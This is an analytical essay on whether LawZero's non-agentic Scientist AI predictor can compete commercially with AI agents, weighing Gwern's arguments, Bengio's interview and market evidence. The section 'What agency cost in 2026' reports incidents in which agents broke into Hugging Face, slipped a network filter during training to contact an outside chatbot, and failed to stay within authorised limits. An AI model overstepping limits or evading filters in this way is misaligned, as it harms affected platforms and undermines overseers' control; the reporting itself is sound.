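People can also make the results worse. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which people and programs play as teams. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. From about 2007, teams increasingly lost because the human player made mistakes, such as clicking on the wrong square. Chess players could learn this quickly because every game has a clear result. A company with no such check on its answers may not find out for years whether its reviewers help.

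The economic argument implies a shift to agents whether or not users are disappointed with answers given as probabilities. As Gwern puts it, people want to be at their destination, not to get good advice about a route, so even a tool that was always right would face competition from agents.

### Choosing what to learn from

Gwern's second reason is that agents will make better predictions, because they can choose their own data and computation. Suppose a chemist wants to find the lowest of 1,000 possible doses at which a compound blocks a protein, and that every higher dose also works. Testing the doses in a fixed order could take 1,000 tests. Testing the middle dose first, and then the middle of whichever half remains, takes at most ten.

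That procedure does produce a saving, but a few lines of ordinary code can carry it out. Gwern counts many kinds of choice as agency, and most of them don't require a system that pursues goals in the world. The last column below shows how the rules of the Scientist AI design apply to his examples.

| What the system chooses | Example | Acts on the world? | Open to a Scientist AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
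| Which parts of a question to focus on | The attention mechanism in transformers | No | Yes |
| How long to compute | More steps on harder questions | No | Yes |
| Which existing examples to train on | Extra practice on the ones it gets wrong | No | Probably, if accuracy on past data guides the choice |
| Which new data to collect | The next assay | Yes | Yes, through people or audited code |
| How to act, learning from the outcome | A robot arm that learns to grip | Yes | Not for the Predictor |

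The last row lists the design's disadvantage. Gwern points out that a dataset of random arm movements would probably contain no successful grips, so a tool trained on it would have nothing to learn from. His other strong example is AlphaGo, a Go program that reached professional level by learning to predict human moves, then became superhuman by playing against itself. But a program can tell from the rules who won a game of Go, whereas a system that designs drugs has to wait for an assay. Without a quick, cheap way to check its results, an agent can't practise millions of times, and it loses much of its advantage over a tool.

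Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent must do at least as well as the best tool, because an agent can always decline to act. He adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful, and that training it can take much more computation. The proof therefore compares ideal systems, and a developer with a fixed budget might still get better predictions by training a predictor. It also does not account for the harm an agent can do while it learns.

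The forum post *Tools want to become agents* argues that when someone asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal, the best plan may be to let the tool itself act, because it may be the most valuable resource available. A perfectly honest Predictor could therefore rate that plan as the most likely to succeed, which would give its users a reason to turn it into an agent even though they chose it because it wasn't one.

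Gwern expects regulation and fear of rare disasters to slow the adoption of agents, or even stop it in places, but he thinks the pressure to adopt them will always remain. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which Gwern lists as an opposing view, argues that narrow tools will win economically despite the benefits of agency.

### LawZero's plan for an agent

In January 2026, Fortune (2026) presented the Scientist AI as an alternative to building ever more autonomous agents. By April, Bengio was describing an agent of his own. Rob Wiblin of the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours asked him whether the design was more compatible with agency than people had realised. Bengio said it was, and that he could have explained this better. He said he had concentrated on predictors without goals while the world was demanding and building agents.

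Under his plan, the Predictor would first serve as a guardrail for other companies' agents. LawZero would then build an agent from the Predictor, using it to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal and how likely it is to meet a safety goal.

Such an agent would not need confident answers to act. Suppose the Predictor gives one laboratory plan a 12% chance of finding a binder this week and another an 8% chance, and both are safe. The agent would choose the first plan despite its low odds. Turning a predictor into an agent doesn't make its predictions sharper. They improve only when a plan's results come back as new data, whether the agent or someone else carries it out.

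Wiblin raised the worry that the system might answer "I don't know" all the time. Bengio replied that it would give a probability and a confidence interval around it. He agreed that the probability could be far from 0 and 1 in fields where the data were thin or the training too short, and said that he wanted this, especially for serious safety questions. A regulator would have good reason to prefer a system that reports its uncertainty this way, but Bengio's reply doesn't explain why a drug company would pay for it.

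He also expects uncertainty about harm to make the guardrail reject more requests, which would directly disadvantage users. But under the log-odds rule in his 2026 paper, hedging both harm estimates towards 50% lets more answers through.

### Would a Scientist AI be competitive?

LawZero says publicly that safety need not reduce performance, and its *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) claims that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. Accuracy here means closeness to the posterior probability, which can itself be 0.55. A system could therefore be accurate in this sense and still leave a customer unsure what to do.

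In the interview, Bengio went further and said that a Scientist AI could be more capable than current models of the same size, because it would reason step by step and focus on causes, which stay the same when circumstances change. Wiblin doubted this, arguing that companies would surely invest in a method that improved their models. Bengio answered that he had not yet published the mathematics. He also thought companies lacked attention more than money, because competition kept them focused on small improvements to what they already had.

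LawZero published the mathematics in July 2026, which rules out the first explanation. The second is plausible but hard to test, because a company that had examined the design and found it weaker would also not have invested.

Direct comparisons would be more informative. Bengio plans to train models with fewer than 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size, trained on the same data. He also plans to retrain larger existing models, but a fall in their benchmark scores would not show that honesty had made them less capable. LawZero found that most of the openly available models it tried did worse on benchmarks after a little further training of any kind, probably because their developers had tuned them to those benchmarks.

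The cost is also uncertain. Bengio said that a guardrail needs less computing than a leading model because it specialises in harm, but he also agreed that a monitor would roughly double a developer's costs, because an agent might find loopholes in a monitor less intelligent than itself. LawZero's planned agent would need about as much computing as the best current systems, which would cost billions of dollars. According to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, the organisation secured C$300 million from the two governments in September 2026. A Scientist AI could easily lose to its rivals because its developer had less money, even if its answers were no more uncertain than theirs.

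Wiblin asked whether a safer but less capable system could still find buyers in banking or the military. Bengio thought early versions would probably be used first in such high-risk fields. He expects reliability to become a more important selling point as AI agents become more common.

### The case that a predictor can't keep up in science

The forum post *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that science is best done by actively seeking information, so LawZero will always be behind laboratories that let their AI explore. The post also argues on theoretical grounds that no amount of passive data can settle some questions about cause without further assumptions. For example, if people who take a vitamin are healthier, the vitamin may improve their health, healthy people may be more likely to take it, or wealth may cause both. An experiment that assigns the vitamin at random can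 decide between these explanations.

A commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes come before effects and that people usually describe causes correctly. The critic answered that a system relying on these would only index what people already know. Both overlook that passive data can include other people's experiments. A Predictor that reads the results of a randomised trial learns what the vitamin does without giving it to anyone.

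Bengio similarly argued that the system could learn practical skills from records of what any agent did and what happened next. This weakens the claim that a non-agentic system must fall behind, but doesn't refute it. Gwern notes that records of expert work leave large gaps, because experts avoid the worst mistakes. A rival might also keep the results of its own experiments secret.

The critic still likes LawZero's short-term plan, because a model that is good at predicting how a request could go wrong would be useful and would make other systems safer.

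### What the spread of agents shows

People worried about AI risk and people selling AI agree that customers want agents. In his 2026 conference talk, *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, Bengio attributes the growth of agents partly to the commercial value of automating human tasks. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, also says that companies are making AI agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. Neither source mentions disappointment with answers given as probabilities.

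McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%. Adoption grew faster than reported benefits, so some buyers may have been acting out of hope or a fear of falling behind.

Revenue is a less precise measure. Reuters, citing an unnamed source, reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026, but that total includes chat subscriptions and plain model access as well as agents. CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* mentions that Anthropic has since become the first AI lab to go public, so its accounts may eventually show how much of its revenue comes from agents, though not why customers chose them.

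Edison Scientific sells Kosmos, an automated research system that reads papers and analyses data for hours before it writes a report. When the company introduced Kosmos in 2025, it said that independent scientists had judged 79.4% of the statements in its reports to be accurate. Roughly one statement in five may therefore be wrong, so certainty can't be the main reason scientists buy the service. The stated benefit is the time saved, although the estimate that one long run did about six months of a scientist's work comes from the company's own collaborators.

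### Predictors in daily use

Weather forecasting has moved towards probabilities. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running a machine-learning model called AIFS as an operational service in February 2025. That version gave a single forecast. In July 2025 the centre added an ensemble version, which gives probabilities. It trained this version with a score that extends the Brier score to quantities such as temperature. If $F(x)$ is the forecast probability that the temperature will be at most $x$, and $y$ is the temperature that occurs, the basic form of the score is

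$$\int \big(F(x)-\mathbf{1}[y\le x]\big)^2\,dx,$$

where the term $\mathbf{1}[y\le x]$ is 1 if the temperature was at most $x$ and 0 otherwise. This adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold, so it rewards a forecast that helps road managers and farmers with different thresholds.

The centre already had a definite forecast and chose to add a hedged one, which is clear evidence that uncertain answers don't always drive developers away from prediction. But weather is an easy case because feedback is quick, governments pay for much of the work, and developers can't sell an agent that improves the weather instead of forecasting it.

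Drug discovery is closer to the questions a Scientist AI would face. Isomorphic Labs and Terray Therapeutics have built models that predict binding, though the predictions are far from certain. Both companies keep their best models private and use them to develop drugs, which suggests an uncertain prediction can be worth more to a company that acts on it than as a product for sale. A business that sold only probabilities might earn much less, even if the probabilities were excellent.

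### What agency cost in 2026

Agents also pose risks that predictors don't. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) describes the widespread alarm that followed and reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun work on a body to set safety standards.

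The incident and others like it delayed several projects:

- OpenAI paused part of the reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks, and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra*.
- Anthropic announced in August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.
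- In September an OpenAI agent got past a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that the company then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models.
- Reuters reported later that month that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

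Two weeks without training, or a cancelled release, can be very expensive for a company in a close race, which strengthens the commercial case for a guardrail. Both companies treated the incidents as a reason to control their agents better, and neither has yet replaced them with a predictor. OpenAI said it would resume the work it paused in September once it was confident in additional safeguards.

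### Do uncertain answers cause the shift?

Developers do seem to be under pressure to build agents, but there is little evidence that uncertain answers cause it. If they did, agents should have spread fastest in fields where predictions are least certain, such as medicine and economics. Instead, they have spread furthest in programming, where answers are quick to check. This pattern fits better with the view that people buy agents to get work done, though it isn't decisive, because quick checks also make agents easier to train.

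An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations. Researchers could offer chemists either predictions or an agent that orders and runs the tests, and vary whether the answers behind each product are uncertain or nearly certain. For the nearly certain answers, they could use compounds that have already been tested but whose results the chemists haven't seen. The prices below are hypothetical.

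| Product | Price if agents sell because they do the work | Price if agents sell because predictions disappoint |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain predictions | $100 | $100 |
| Nearly certain predictions | $160 | $270 |
| Agent with uncertain predictions | $300 | $300 |
| Agent with nearly certain predictions | $360 | $300 |

In the first case, chemists would pay $200 extra for an agent regardless of how certain the predictions were. In the second, they would pay $200 extra when the predictions were uncertain but only $30 when they were nearly certain, so most of the demand for agents would come from doubt about the answers. No one appears to have run such a trial. Records of customers who cancelled a prediction service would also help, especially if they showed whether customers cancelled more often after hedged answers than after confident wrong ones.

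As of December 2026, no developer appears to have said publicly that it dropped a calibrated predictor because its answers were too uncertain. This is only weak evidence that none has, because few companies have sold a general-purpose calibrated predictor and companies rarely explain why they end a product. The closest commercial case in Gwern's essay is YouTube, which replaced a system that predicted the next video with one trained by reinforcement learning. He cites it as an example of agents being more competitive and doesn't attribute the change to uncertainty.

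LawZero is the best-documented case of a developer moving from a predictor towards an agent. It chose to be a non-profit partly to protect itself from market pressure, yet in July 2026 it listed agentic extensions among its current research directions. According to Wiblin, the main practical objection to the original design is that people want agents and the Scientist AI isn't one. Bengio gave the same reason for the change, and LawZero still intends to build its agent on the Predictor's probabilities.
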